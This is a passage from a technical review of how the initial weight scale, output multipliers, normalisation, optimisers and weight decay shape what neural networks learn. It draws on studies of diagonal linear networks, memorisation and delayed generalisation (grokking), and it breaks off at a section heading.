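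Large steps also reduce u_i v_i, but they can make the solution less sparse. The reduction can differ between coefficients, and small differences in starting scale can greatly change the solution. In the example β₁ + 0.8β₂ = 1, β₁ ought to be the large coefficient. If its weights start at 0.0001 and those for β₂ start at 0.01, the lower scale leaves β₁ close to zero, and the solution is about (0.001, 1.25) instead of (0.88, 0.14).

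*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) showed that full-batch gradient descent with large steps suffers from this problem. The experiment used 20 examples with 30 inputs each, three of which had non-zero coefficients, and training started from α = 0.1. As the step size increased, the test loss fell for SGD and rose for gradient descent.

At the start of training, the full-batch gradient is largest for the inputs that matter, so the effective scale shrinks most for their coefficients. The gradient from one random example is spread about evenly over all inputs, so SGD shrinks every scale by a similar amount. The difference is greatest when the step size is just below the point where training diverges. Gradient descent then makes the important coefficients oscillate, and they drift towards zero. Even and colleagues proved the formula for the effective scale,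 but their account of how the reduction is distributed across coefficients rests partly on the observation that the first few steps largely determine this distribution.

### Why the loss function matters

The squared loss reaches zero at finite weights, and training stops there. Classifiers usually minimise the logistic loss or its multiclass version, cross-entropy. With two classes, an example's margin m is the model's output multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1), and the logistic loss is about e^(−m) when m is large. This loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues.

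Suppose the diagonal network has one training example with inputs 1 and 0.8 and label +1. The formula β_i = 2α² sinh(z_i) still holds, but β₁ + 0.8β₂ equals the margin m, which keeps increasing during training. Dividing by m gives the earlier equation with α²/m in place of α². Training to margin m from scale α therefore gives coefficients in the same proportions as training with the squared loss from scale α/√m. As m goes to infinity, the coefficients approach the sparse direction (1, 0) from every starting scale.

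The dependence on α disappears in the limit, but extremely slowly. Starting from α = 1, the coefficients reach the proportions of the α = 0.01 solution only at m = 10,000. The loss is then about e^(−10,000), far below the smallest positive double-precision number. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) studies this trade-off between initialisation scale and training accuracy, with diagonal linear networks as its main solvable case.

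*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) extends the long-training result to non-linear networks whose output scales as a power of their weights, with the margin measured relative to the size of the weights. For a diagonal network of depth D, Woodworth and colleagues note that the logistic loss favours a small sum of |β_i|^(2/D), whereas the squared loss with small initialisation favours a small ℓ1 norm at every depth. The two losses can therefore lead to different sparse solutions when D is three or more.

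Initialisation scale still matters for classifiers at realistic training lengths. Woodworth and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on handwritten digits until the cross-entropy loss was below 10⁻⁵. The test error was about 1.4% for initialisation scales α up to 2, but 2.4% for α of 50 or more.

### Do non-linear networks behave the same way?

No formula like Q(β) is known for ordinary non-linear networks, but two-layer ReLU networks show a similar transition. Woodworth and colleagues trained networks with one input and 10,000 hidden units to fit a few points. The networks joined the points with straight lines when initialised with small weights, and with smooth curves resembling cubic splines when initialised with large ones. Each ReLU unit can add one kink to the curve, so a function with few kinks is roughly the counterpart of a sparse β. Changing the relative scale of the two layers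 altered the smooth curves but not the straight lines.

They also trained networks of two, three and five layers on ten points from a circle, labelled by a three-unit network, until the training loss fell below 10⁻⁹. The tangent kernel barely changed during training when the initial weights were large. With smaller initial weights, the kernel changed and the test error could be lower.

Matrix factorisation learns its strongest components first, but it is less clear that large networks do. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tracked the singular values and vectors of weight matrices during training, in networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. The top singular vectors stabilised before the others, as incremental learning would produce, but this order alone does not link the effect to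 the initialisation scale. Yunis also argues that real networks differ from the simple models in an important respect, mode connectivity, which is whether trained networks can be joined by a path along which the loss stays low.

The clearest evidence that rich training can change what a non-linear network learns comes from a task with a known solution. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks to judge whether two symbols, each a random vector with d entries, are the same. Training uses pairs drawn from a fixed set of L symbols and testing uses new symbols, so memorising the training set doesn't help. Tong and Pehlevan varied the output multiplier c rather than the starting weights, and adjusted the learning rate to match.

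Four hidden units are enough to solve the task. Two respond to the sum of the two symbols along some direction, one when it is positive and the other when it is negative. The other two respond in the same way to the difference between the symbols, and their output weights are negative and much larger in magnitude. If the symbols are identical, the difference is zero and the output is positive, which means "same". If they are not, the sum and the difference are typically of similar size, so the larger weights on the difference make the output negative in most cases, which means "different".

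Rich training finds this kind of solution. A hidden unit's weights for the two symbols became nearly parallel or nearly opposite. An approximate theory predicts about 97.5% test accuracy from only five training symbols, regardless of d, and the richest network closely matched the predictions. A lazy network's hidden weights cannot line up this way. Tong and Pehlevan proved that the error of an infinitely wide lazy network is at most of order exp(−L/d²). By this bound, doubling d could require four times as many symbols, and their simulations were consistent with that. The lazy networks needed far more symbols than the rich ones, and their accuracy depended strongly on d.

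The theory is less complete for rich networks than for lazy ones. Tong and Pehlevan proved that parallel and opposite weights maximise the average margin, but only for quadratic units with fixed output weights and an unlimited number of symbols. The accuracy formula for ReLU networks comes from a heuristic approximation.

The advantage carried over to pictures of random bit patterns and of pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares. In both tasks, rich networks generalised from fewer training shapes and coped better with larger images. An earlier study had found that a similar network did no better than chance on pentominoes unless it was trained on easier examples first, but the rich networks did not need this help. In a third task, the networks judged whether two photographs from CIFAR-100 belonged to the same class, using classes absent from training. Richer networks again tended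 to do better, but the richest network did worst, possibly because it overfitted the limited set of training images.

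## What the scale of the weights changes in a practical deep network

Tong and Pehlevan changed the output multiplier without changing the starting weights, while Woodworth and colleagues changed the starting weights. These changes have much the same effect in a small network without normalisation layers, but their effects can differ greatly in a practical deep network. Shrinking the weights there also changes the gradients and training speed, by amounts that depend on the architecture and the optimiser.

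### How a signal changes with depth

Engineers first studied weight scale because deep networks often failed to train when it was wrong. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, followed the variance of the signal from layer to layer. Signals keep their size on the way forward under the usual default, γ = 0.5, which makes the variance of the weights Var(W) = 1/n_in for a unit with n_in inputs. Gradients travel backwards, and each unit collects them from n_out units in the next layer, so they keep their size if Var(W) = 1/n_out. The compromise, known as Xavier initialisation, is

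Var(W) = 2/(n_in + n_out).

The common heuristic at the time drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. These weights have variance 1/(3n), so each layer cut the signal's variance to a third.

This analysis treats the units as linear, which is reasonable for tanh units near zero but not for ReLU. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) corrected it for ReLU. ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric set of values to zero, which halves their mean square, so the weights need twice the variance. The He rule therefore sets the standard deviation to √(2/n_in), which is √2 times the default.

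Errors in the scale compound with depth. If each of L layers shrinks the signal by a factor β, the output shrinks by β^L. A 20-layer ReLU network that starts at half the He scale has an output about a million (2²⁰) times smaller. The gradient for one layer's weights passes through the other 19 layers, so it is about 2¹⁹ times smaller. The weights are also half as large, so their relative change under plain gradient descent is at first about 2¹⁸ (260,000) times slower. Even starting every layer 10% below the He scale would reduce the output to about an eighth.

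Xavier initialisation makes the weights in a ReLU network too small by a factor of √2 per layer, which compounds to about 2,000 over 22 layers and 33,000 over 30. Kaiming He and colleagues proposed a rule that corrects for this factor. They found that a 22-layer network trained with either rule, but a 30-layer network trained with theirs and stalled with Xavier. In a 14-layer network, where both rules worked, the difference in scale had no clear effect on accuracy. The error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 33.90% with Xavier and 33.82% with the He rule.

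### Weight scale, output multiplier and temperature

Scaling all the weights of a bias-free, L-layer ReLU network by α is equivalent to multiplying its output by c = α^L, provided that the run with scaled weights uses a learning rate α² times as large. Classifiers convert outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each output and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Many versions first divide the outputs by a temperature T, which is the same as setting c = 1/T. A multiplier of 1/16 is therefore a temperature of 16, and corresponds to α = 0.25 in a two-layer network but α = 0.87 in a 20-layer one.

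The factor α² in the result of Yeom and colleagues arises because the scaled weights need steps α times as large, but their gradients are 1/α times as large. The gradients shrink because the same absolute change is a smaller fraction of a larger weight. Halving the weights of a three-layer network at an unchanged learning rate therefore has the same effect as setting c = 1/8 and quadrupling the learning rate. If test accuracy improves, either the smaller c or the higher learning rate might be responsible.

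The best learning rate depends on the scale. Atanasov and colleagues swept the multiplier c and the learning rate together over many orders of magnitude, and found that the best rate was proportional to 1/c² for large c and to c^(−2/L) for small c. Multiplying by α² converts these into rates for weights scaled by α, which gives α^(2−2L) for large α and a constant for small α. An experimenter can therefore keep roughly the same learning rate when shrinking the weights, but has to divide it by 64 when doubling the already large weights of a four-layer network.

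To keep the first steps in proportion to the weights, Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024), in *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*, multiplied the learning rate by α^(2−L). This makes the rate very large when α is small. Networks with small starting weights then trained normally if the resulting rate was low enough for the later part of the run. If it was too high, the weights overshot the useful range and training diverged or the outputs collapsed to zero.

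The equivalence between weight scale and output multiplier fails for many common designs. If a ReLU network starts with non-zero biases, shrinking all its parameters leaves an output that depends mainly on the biases. Shrinking the weights of a tanh network makes it nearly linear, while enlarging them pushes its units' outputs towards ±1, where gradients vanish. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also breaks the equivalence unless its coefficient is divided by α².

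A multiplier scales the network's output throughout training, not only at the start. In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) trained image and text classifiers and found that generalisation depended strongly on the temperature but only weakly on the size of the initial outputs. This fits the theory of lazy training, in which a network with zero initial output can still be lazy if its multiplier is large.

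### How normalisation turns weight scale into a learning rate

Most practical networks contain normalisation layers. Batch normalisation rescales the summed input of each unit to have mean zero and variance one across a batch of examples. Layer normalisation does the same across the units of a layer for a single example. If all the weights of the preceding layer double, the sums and their standard deviation also double, so the normalised values stay the same.

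The weight scale still affects training. Write L(w) for the loss as a function of that layer's weights, so L(αw) = L(w) for every α > 0. Differentiating both sides gives

∇L(αw) = ∇L(w)/α.

Smaller weights therefore have larger gradients. Let ‖w‖ be the length of the weight vector and ŵ = w/‖w‖ its direction, which is all that the output depends on. A gradient step changes the weights, relative to their length, by

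η∇L(w)/‖w‖ = (η/‖w‖²) ∇L(ŵ).

*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) showed that, with normalisation, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², so halving the weights quadruples it.

This effect can reverse within one step. The gradient is perpendicular to w, because moving along w does not change the loss, so every step makes the weights longer. Suppose η = 0.1 and the gradient has length 1 when ‖w‖ = 1. One step from there raises ‖w‖ only to 1.005. If ‖w‖ starts at 0.01 instead, the gradient has length 100 and the step has length 10, so ‖w‖ jumps to about 10. The effective learning rate then drops from 1,000 to 0.001, a hundredth of the rate after starting from ‖w‖ = 1, so the very small starting weights lead to slow training.

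Van Laarhoven trained a four-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. Test error was roughly constant across combinations of learning rate and weight decay that gave the same effective learning rate. When he reset the weights to length one after every update, the strength of the weight decay had almost no effect.

Yeom and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate multiplier. This result therefore concerns c, not the size of the weights in general. In one of their networks, VGG-19 with batch normalisation, shrinking the weights in the layers before the normalisation steps would have changed those layers' effective learning rates but not the network's output.

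Scale invariance is seldom exact across a whole network. Normalisation layers add a small constant to the variance before dividing, so the invariance fails for extremely small weights, which can matter in language models. The final output layer is usually not followed by normalisation. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes many matrices in modern language models as only approximately scale-invariant. It also notes that the trainable gains in normalisation layers can compensate for a change in the size of the next matrix.

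### Adam and weight decay

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. This cancels most of the 1/α change in the gradient but not the change in the size of the weights. For a normalised layer, van Laarhoven found an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖ under Adam, so halving the weights doubles the rate instead of quadrupling it.

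Adam adds a constant ε, typically 10⁻⁸, to the denominator of its update to avoid dividing by zero. In the 20-layer network at half the He scale, a gradient that would have been 0.001 shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The constant then dominates the denominator, so Adam no longer compensates for the small gradient.

With weight decay, the length of the weights gradually stops depending on their starting scale. In a normalised layer, gradient steps lengthen the weights and decay shortens them until the two effects balance. For AdamW, the version of Adam that applies decay directly to the weights, *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) gives the balancing length of a K×C matrix as about √(KCη/λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. The relative size of each update is then proportional to √(ηλ). Neither the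 balancing length nor the relative update size depends on the starting scale α.

With learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 0.1, a typical weight ends up of order 0.1 from any starting scale at which the network can train. Each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ, so at a constant learning rate the contribution of the starting weights falls by about 63% every 10,000 steps. The starting scale therefore matters mainly early in training, although features the network learns during that period may persist. Experiments on delayed generalisation show that weight decay can also change what a network eventually learns when its starting weights are large.

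The effect of weight decay depends on how it is applied. If it is added to the loss as a penalty, Adam rescales it along with the gradient. According to *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025), the layers then no longer settle at a common ratio of gradient to weight. Without weight decay, the weights of normalised layers keep growing and their updates keep shrinking relative to the weights.

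Wen and colleagues removed the drift in weight size. Their optimiser holds the length of each matrix at its initial value R and takes steps of length ηR. If the loss depends only on the matrix's direction, R cancels and the starting scale has no effect. On language models of 1.2 billion parameters, one version matched AdamW's loss with 20–30% better data efficiency. They did not apply the constraint to embeddings or normalisation gains, whose size can carry information.

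### Residual connections and unequal layers

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the signal has a path that bypasses the block's weights. Suppose a network has ten two-layer blocks, each scaled so that its output is as long as its input and roughly perpendicular to it. Each addition then doubles the squared length of the signal, so the final signal is about 2⁵ = 32 times as long as the network's input. Halving all the weights reduces each block's output to a quarter of its input's length, and the final signal is only about 1.35 times as long as the network's input. In a plain 20-layer network, halving all the weights would shrink the output about a millionfold.

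Arpit, Campos and Bengio (2019), in *How to Initialize your Network?*, found a scale for residual networks that works at any depth. Multiplying the output of each of B blocks by 1/√B multiplies the squared length of the signal across the network by (1 + 1/B)^B, which lies between 2 and e. Small weights also delay training less in a residual network than in a plain one. The gradient for one layer of a two-layer block depends on the other layer in that block, not on every other layer in the network, so the weights initially grow more like those in a product of two factors than those in a product of twenty.

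Changing the relative scale of layers can alter training even when the output stays the same. Transformers, the networks behind language models, compare positions in a text through the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. Doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) rescaled such pairs in a partly trained model with 124 million parameters. The validation loss barely changed at the restart, but the final perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was 3.78 higher than the original model's. Periodically restoring the balance within each pair brought the final perplexity to within 0.02 of the original's.

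Kim proved that for two equivalent AdamW runs to stay equivalent, a weight multiplied by s needs its learning rate multiplied by s and its ε and weight decay coefficient divided by s. A single learning rate for the whole network cannot meet this condition if some weights are scaled up and others are scaled down.

The table shows the immediate effect of halving different weights. A relative step is the size of an update divided by the size of the weights, compared with the same ratio in the unaltered network. The figures assume that the loss responds to the output as before and that Adam's ε is negligible.

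| Change | Starting output | Relative step, SGD | Relative step, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve all L layers, no normalisation | ÷ 2^L | ÷ 2^(L−2) | × 2 |
| Halve one layer before normalisation | unchanged | × 4 | × 2 |
| Halve the output layer only | ÷ 2 | output layer × 2, others ÷ 2 | output layer × 2, others unchanged |
| Halve the query matrix, double the key matrix | unchanged | query × 4, key ÷ 4 | query × 2, key ÷ 2 |

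### How to compare scales fairly

Even with a fixed learning rate, a sweep over weight scales can also vary the effective learning rate. In a normalised network trained with SGD, reducing the weight scale α from 1 to 0.3 raises the initial effective rate about elevenfold. If accuracy peaks at 0.3, the experimenter may conclude that an intermediate scale is best when the learning rate was too low for α = 1. Tuning the learning rate separately at each scale guards against this error.

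Yeom and colleagues tested a grid of multipliers and learning rates, with three random seeds per setting. They used SGD without momentum, weight decay, a learning-rate schedule or data augmentation, any of which could have interacted with the scale. The six-point advantage of c = 1/16 over c = 1 was measured with the best learning rate for each, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain it.

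Tuning does not show why one scale generalises better than another. Arpit and colleagues argue that good initialisation helps generalisation partly because it permits larger learning rates, which earlier studies associate with lower test error. A scale might therefore perform best in a tuned comparison only because it permits larger learning rates. Publishing the whole grid, not just the best result at each scale, lets readers check for this.

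Runs should have comparable training loss as well as the same number of steps. Equal steps can leave small-scale runs unfinished, and large-scale runs can have the opposite problem. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found this second problem when re-examining a study of the volume hypothesis that had reported that networks trained with SGD generalised about as well as random networks that happened to fit the data.

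The earlier study drew initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1. This made the outputs so large that once a network classified the training examples correctly, the loss became tiny, the gradients almost vanished and training effectively stopped. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 handwritten digits. With the original initialisation, test accuracy averaged 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random networks. With He initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while random networks did not improve, because rescaling a bias-free ReLU network does not change its classifications.

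Once a ReLU classifier classifies every training example correctly, multiplying one layer's weights by ten lowers the cross-entropy loss without changing any prediction. Two runs with equal loss may therefore separate the classes by very different margins, so matching the raw loss would not have been enough. Peleg and Hein instead divided each output by an estimate of how fast the network's output can change with its input, which removes the effect of weight size.

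Runs that never fit the training data should be reported separately, because their test error doesn't measure generalisation. Vysogorets and colleagues trained two networks from enlarged weights. The fully connected network, started at α = 1,000, fitted its training images of clothing but reached only 75% test accuracy, ten points below the unscaled network. The convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, did no better than chance for any α above 1.8 at any learning rate they tried, and its outputs often collapsed to zero. Averaging the two results would suggest that large weights cause severe overfitting, although the convolutional network never learned its training data. Dropping the failed runs without saying so would hide how narrow the workable range of α can be.

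Anyone reporting a scale experiment also has to say which layers they scaled. Someone who shrinks only the layers before normalisation, and trains for a long time with weight decay, may find no effect and conclude that initialisation scale is irrelevant, even though a smaller output multiplier would have changed the result. Shrinking only the output layer by a factor of ten can also mislead. It gives the same starting function as an output multiplier of c = 0.1, but under SGD the output layer's first relative step is 100 times larger than with the multiplier. The output layer can then grow back quickly, so the network may spend little of its training at the smaller scale.

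## Large initial weights in trained networks: memorisation and delayed generalisation

A network with large enough initial weights can classify every training image correctly and still do no better than chance on new images. Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, produced this result by changing only the standard deviation σ of the first layer's initial weights, while keeping Xavier initialisation for the output layer. They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (about 100,000 small photographs of house-number digits). They used SGD with a fixed learning rate and no weight decay, and trained most networks until they fitted every training image.

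The size of the effect depended on the type of hidden unit. With sine units, which output the sine of their summed input, test accuracy fell to around chance on all three datasets as σ grew. With ReLU units it also fell, but levelled off above chance. Four-layer networks behaved similarly on CIFAR-10.

A badly matched learning rate could produce the same result, because each update changes large weights by a smaller fraction of their size. To check this, Mehta and colleagues fixed σ at 1 in the sine network and varied the first layer's learning rate. Test accuracy stayed near chance over a wide range of rates, and at still higher rates the network stopped fitting the training data.

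Enlarging only the first layer's initial weights in a ReLU network also makes that layer's updates smaller and the output layer's updates larger, relative to the size of each layer's weights. Most of the learning then happens in the output layer, while the first layer's features hardly change.

### Why sine units memorise

If the first layer barely moves, the network is a linear model with fixed features. Its prediction for a new image depends on how similar that image's features are to those of the training images. For sine units with random phases, the average similarity of two inputs x and x′ is proportional to

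exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2),

which is a Gaussian kernel of width 1/σ. For two images at distance 1, it is 0.61 at σ = 1, 0.011 at σ = 3 and about 2 × 10⁻²² at σ = 10. With such a narrow kernel, each image resembles only itself. The output layer can still fit the training labels by adjusting the prediction for each image separately, but a test image has almost nothing in common with any of them.

The networks in the experiments had no phases. The exact average for one unit is then

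½[exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2) − exp(−σ²‖x + x′‖²/2)],

which is also tiny for large σ unless x′ is close to x or −x. Mehta and colleagues state a bound that contains only the first exponential. It holds when the inner product of x and x′ is not negative, as with images whose pixel values are all zero or above, but it fails for x′ = −x.

Multiplying the first layer's weights by ten multiplies every ReLU feature by ten and leaves the angles between feature vectors unchanged, so similar images still have similar features however large σ is. A ReLU network can therefore generalise to some extent even if its first-layer weights never change, which fits the smaller drop in accuracy.

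### High frequencies that survive training

The sine result can also be understood in terms of frequency. A unit sin(w·x) oscillates faster as w gets longer, so the units of an untrained network oscillate rapidly when σ is large. Mehta and colleagues found that the first layer's gradients shrank relative to its weights as σ grew, so training hardly changed the frequencies when σ was large.

Something similar happens in any lazy network. With the squared loss, a linearised network that fits its training data ends at

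f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

Here f₀ is the untrained network's function, and y − f₀(X) lists its errors on the training inputs X. The vector k(x) contains the tangent kernel's values between x and each training input, and the matrix K contains its values between each pair of training inputs. Training can only add a combination of kernel functions to f₀. If these functions are smooth, they cannot cancel rapid variation of f₀ between the training points, so the trained network retains it.

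Suppose the input is a single number, the training inputs are whole numbers and the untrained network computes A sin(πx). This wave is zero at every training input, so training makes the same correction as it would from an initial output of zero. The wave therefore stays in the final function and adds an error of size A halfway between neighbouring training points, just as the hidden matrix entry stays at α² in matrix completion. In a bias-free three-layer ReLU network, doubling all the initial weights makes the initial output f₀, and any part of it that remains after training, eight times as large.

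Experiments on lazy training often subtract the untrained network's output, which removes this leftover from initialisation. The features still stay random, which is the other drawback of a large initial scale.

### Whether training examples help one another

Mehta and colleagues argue that a network memorises when learning one example does little for the others. A small SGD step on example i changes the loss on example j by about −η⟨∇ℓᵢ, ∇ℓⱼ⟩, where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the step has almost no effect on example j. Their gradient-alignment measure for a class is

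Ω = (average of ⟨∇ℓᵢ, ∇ℓⱼ⟩ over pairs i ≠ j) / (average of ‖∇ℓᵢ‖)²,

and they take the mean over all classes. Ω equals 1 when every image in a class has the same gradient and 0 when all the gradients are perpendicular.

This measure helps explain why scale affects ReLU networks even though enlarging their weights changes only the size of the outputs. Scale has this effect through the loss. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the outputs is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a label vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

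With ten classes and tiny outputs, every probability is 0.1. All images in a class then have the same gradient with respect to the outputs, −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others, so their alignment Ω is 1. With huge outputs, the network gives one class a probability of almost 1. A correctly classified image then has a gradient near zero, while a misclassified image has −1 for the correct class and +1 for the predicted one. If the initial predictions are spread evenly over the ten classes, Ω is about 0.56. Through the chain rule, this misalignment also affects the weight gradients. Raising the softmax temperature in proportion to the outputs removes it.

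In the experiments, alignment and test accuracy both fell as σ grew. A version of the measure for hidden features was higher in convolutional networks, which generalised better, and lower after Mehta and colleagues shuffled the labels. These are correlations, and they did not hold at very small σ, where high alignment no longer came with better test accuracy.

### Flat minima and random networks

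Another proposed explanation is the flatness of the loss around the trained weights. *On the Relationship Between Small Initialization and Flatness in Deep Networks* (2024) reports that networks reached zero training error from every initialisation scale, but SGD from a smaller scale often found flatter minima and generalised better. It measures flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. The experiments used deep linear networks for low-rank matrix recovery and non-linear networks for classification.

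In matrix sensing, flatness is closely related to the nuclear norm discussed earlier. With symmetric measurement matrices, the trace at zero loss is (4/m) Σᵢ ‖AᵢU‖². For many random normal measurements, this is close to a constant times the sum of the squared entries of U, and that sum equals the nuclear norm of UUᵀ. The flattest fit is therefore roughly the one with the smallest nuclear norm, so flatness adds little to the explanation.

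Vysogorets and colleagues showed that multiplying all the weights of a bias-free ReLU classifier by α, while raising the softmax temperature to keep the predictions the same, divides the second derivatives of the loss by α². Doubling the weights in this way makes the minimum look four times flatter, so comparisons of flatness across initialisation scales have to account for the size of the final weights.

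Peleg and Hein provide evidence that the harm comes from training and not from the large weights themselves. In the digit experiment described earlier, large weights removed most of SGD's advantage over random drawing but did not change how well the randomly drawn networks generalised.

Unfinished training explains only part of this. After one epoch from a good initialisation, networks trained with SGD had normalised losses comparable to those of random networks and of networks trained with SGD from large weights. At equal normalised loss, they were still more accurate than the random networks. Widening the networks also improved the results of SGD but had little effect on those of random networks. The training sets were tiny, because the number of networks that must be drawn at random before one fits grows exponentially with the number of examples.

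### Generalisation long after the data have been fitted

Mehta and colleagues stopped training most networks once they fitted the training data, so their experiments could have missed a later rise in test accuracy. Researchers first reported this delayed rise, called grokking, in small networks learning modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97. In a typical run from *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026), a network had learned its 1,882 training pairs by step 1,000 but did not reach 99% accuracy on the remaining 7,527 until step 33,000.

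Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, showed that large initial weights can cause the same delay in other tasks. Their explanation uses the weight norm R, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. For many values of R, they trained a network while holding its norm at R by rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the final training and test losses. Plotted against R, the training loss was L-shaped, high for small R and flat near zero above some value. The test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate norm R_c.

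A network that starts with R well above R_c quickly finds weights that fit the training data. The training loss then provides almost no gradient, so nothing in the loss moves the network towards R_c. Weight decay does. Let μ be the weight decay coefficient (λ stands for eigenvalues below). If decay is the only force left, R shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ημ per step, and the network reaches R_c after about

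ln(R₀/R_c)/(ημ)

steps, where R₀ is the initial norm. The delay is thus inversely proportional to the weight decay.

Liu and colleagues first tested this on a three-layer tanh network that learned to imitate another network of the same design from 100 examples. Starting from half the standard scale, it generalised quickly with or without weight decay. Starting from twice the standard scale, it did not generalise within 100,000 steps without weight decay. It generalised late with a weight decay of μ = 0.03 and much sooner with μ = 1. The time to fit the training data did not depend on μ.

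They then produced delayed generalisation on real data by reducing the training set and enlarging the initial weights. One experiment used 1,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. If R_c corresponds to the standard scale, the formula gives about 2,200 steps for μ = 1 and 22,000 for μ = 0.1, with initial weights nine times that scale and η = 0.001. Over roughly this range, the measured time was inversely proportional to μ, as predicted. With weaker decay, the network generalised sooner than predicted, possibly because training itself provided some regularisation.

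A recurrent network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with initial weights six times the standard size, fitted the data within about 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000 steps. The effect was weaker than in modular arithmetic, and more training data reduced or removed it. In a molecular task, a network with initial weights three times the standard size showed a delayed drop in test loss without weight decay, so delayed generalisation does not always require explicit decay.

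Networks learning modular arithmetic can grok from a standard initialisation because their weights first grow as they memorise the training pairs. Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated the delay in a small transformer by holding its weight norm at 0.8 times the initial value. Because they fixed the norm for the whole run, their experiment does not isolate the effect of its starting value.

### From lazy to rich training without weight decay

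Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found delayed generalisation in networks whose weight norm rose during training. One was a two-layer network with 100 hidden units that learned addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent without weight decay. Because its norm rose, a decrease to a suitable value cannot explain the delayed generalisation. Kumar and colleagues proposed instead that the network first fits the data with its nearly fixed initial features, and only later learns features that generalise.

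They analysed this in a model with D inputs and N hidden units,

f(x) = (c/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + εh²/2,

where c is the output multiplier and ε sets how strongly the units respond to the square of their input. The target is ½(β·x)² for a fixed direction β. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn this target, because its initial kernel strongly favours linear functions. A network that turns its hidden weights towards β needs far fewer. Grokking can occur when the number of examples lies between these two requirements.

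The test loss was consistent with this account. Early in training, the network fitted the examples partly with a linear function of the input. The target was purely quadratic, so the test loss rose. Later the hidden weights turned towards β, the linear part cancelled out and the test loss fell. The network never generalised with 50 training examples, generalised late with 120 and generalised without delay with 500.

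A larger c lengthened the delay, because features change more slowly in a lazier network, and as c goes to infinity the test loss stays high. A small c removed the delay. Kumar and colleagues also removed the delay in the *Omnigrok* experiment on digits by lowering c without changing the enlarged weights, so the size of the weights mattered there largely because it made the network lazy. Changing c also worked in the small transformer.

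In this account, weight decay also pushes the network out of the lazy regime, because it keeps changing the tangent kernel. In the transformer, raising μ from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising c from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. Kumar and colleagues cite a theorem that the kernel changes at a rate proportional to μ, so their account predicts the same inverse law as *Omnigrok*. Experiments that vary only the weight decay therefore cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

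The lazy-to-rich account does not cover every case either. The transformer trained with AdamW departed from its linear approximation early in training but still generalised late. Delayed feature learning may therefore occur in a network that is no longer strictly lazy.

### Does the weight norm determine when a network generalises?

Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, trained networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers on subsets of MNIST, with initial weights at eight times the standard scale. At each depth, the weight norms followed nearly the same path for two training-set sizes, but test accuracy rose at different times. The rank of the hidden features tracked these differences better, falling as accuracy rose. In 8- and 12-layer networks trained on 7,000 images, test accuracy rose in two separate stages, although the weight norm fell smoothly throughout.

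These results rule out a single critical norm for all amounts of data. *Omnigrok* did not propose one, since the range of norms that generalised in its experiments widened with more data. The link between feature rank and accuracy is only a correlation.

Fan and colleagues concluded that deeper networks are more prone to grokking, but they used the same α at every depth. Ignoring biases, multiplying the weights by 8 multiplies the output of a 4-layer network by about 4,000 and that of a 12-layer network by about 7 × 10¹⁰. The deeper networks therefore started with far larger outputs, which may partly explain their longer delay.

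*Omnigrok* also relied on earlier work describing a "Goldilocks zone", a range of weight norms in which the loss has unusually many directions of positive curvature and networks train well. Vysogorets and colleagues showed that the norm alone does not define this zone, because a bias-free ReLU network of any norm can lie inside it, given a suitable softmax temperature. With large weights and an ordinary temperature, the curvature disappears because the predicted probabilities are nearly all 0 or 1. Lying in the zone also did not guarantee successful training. For their convolutional network, the zone extended from α = 1 to α = 18, but the network failed to learn for any α above 1.8. These findings about curvature do not contradict the measured U-shaped test loss, but they support the view that weight size matters through its effect on the network's outputs.

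### Measurements of a critical norm

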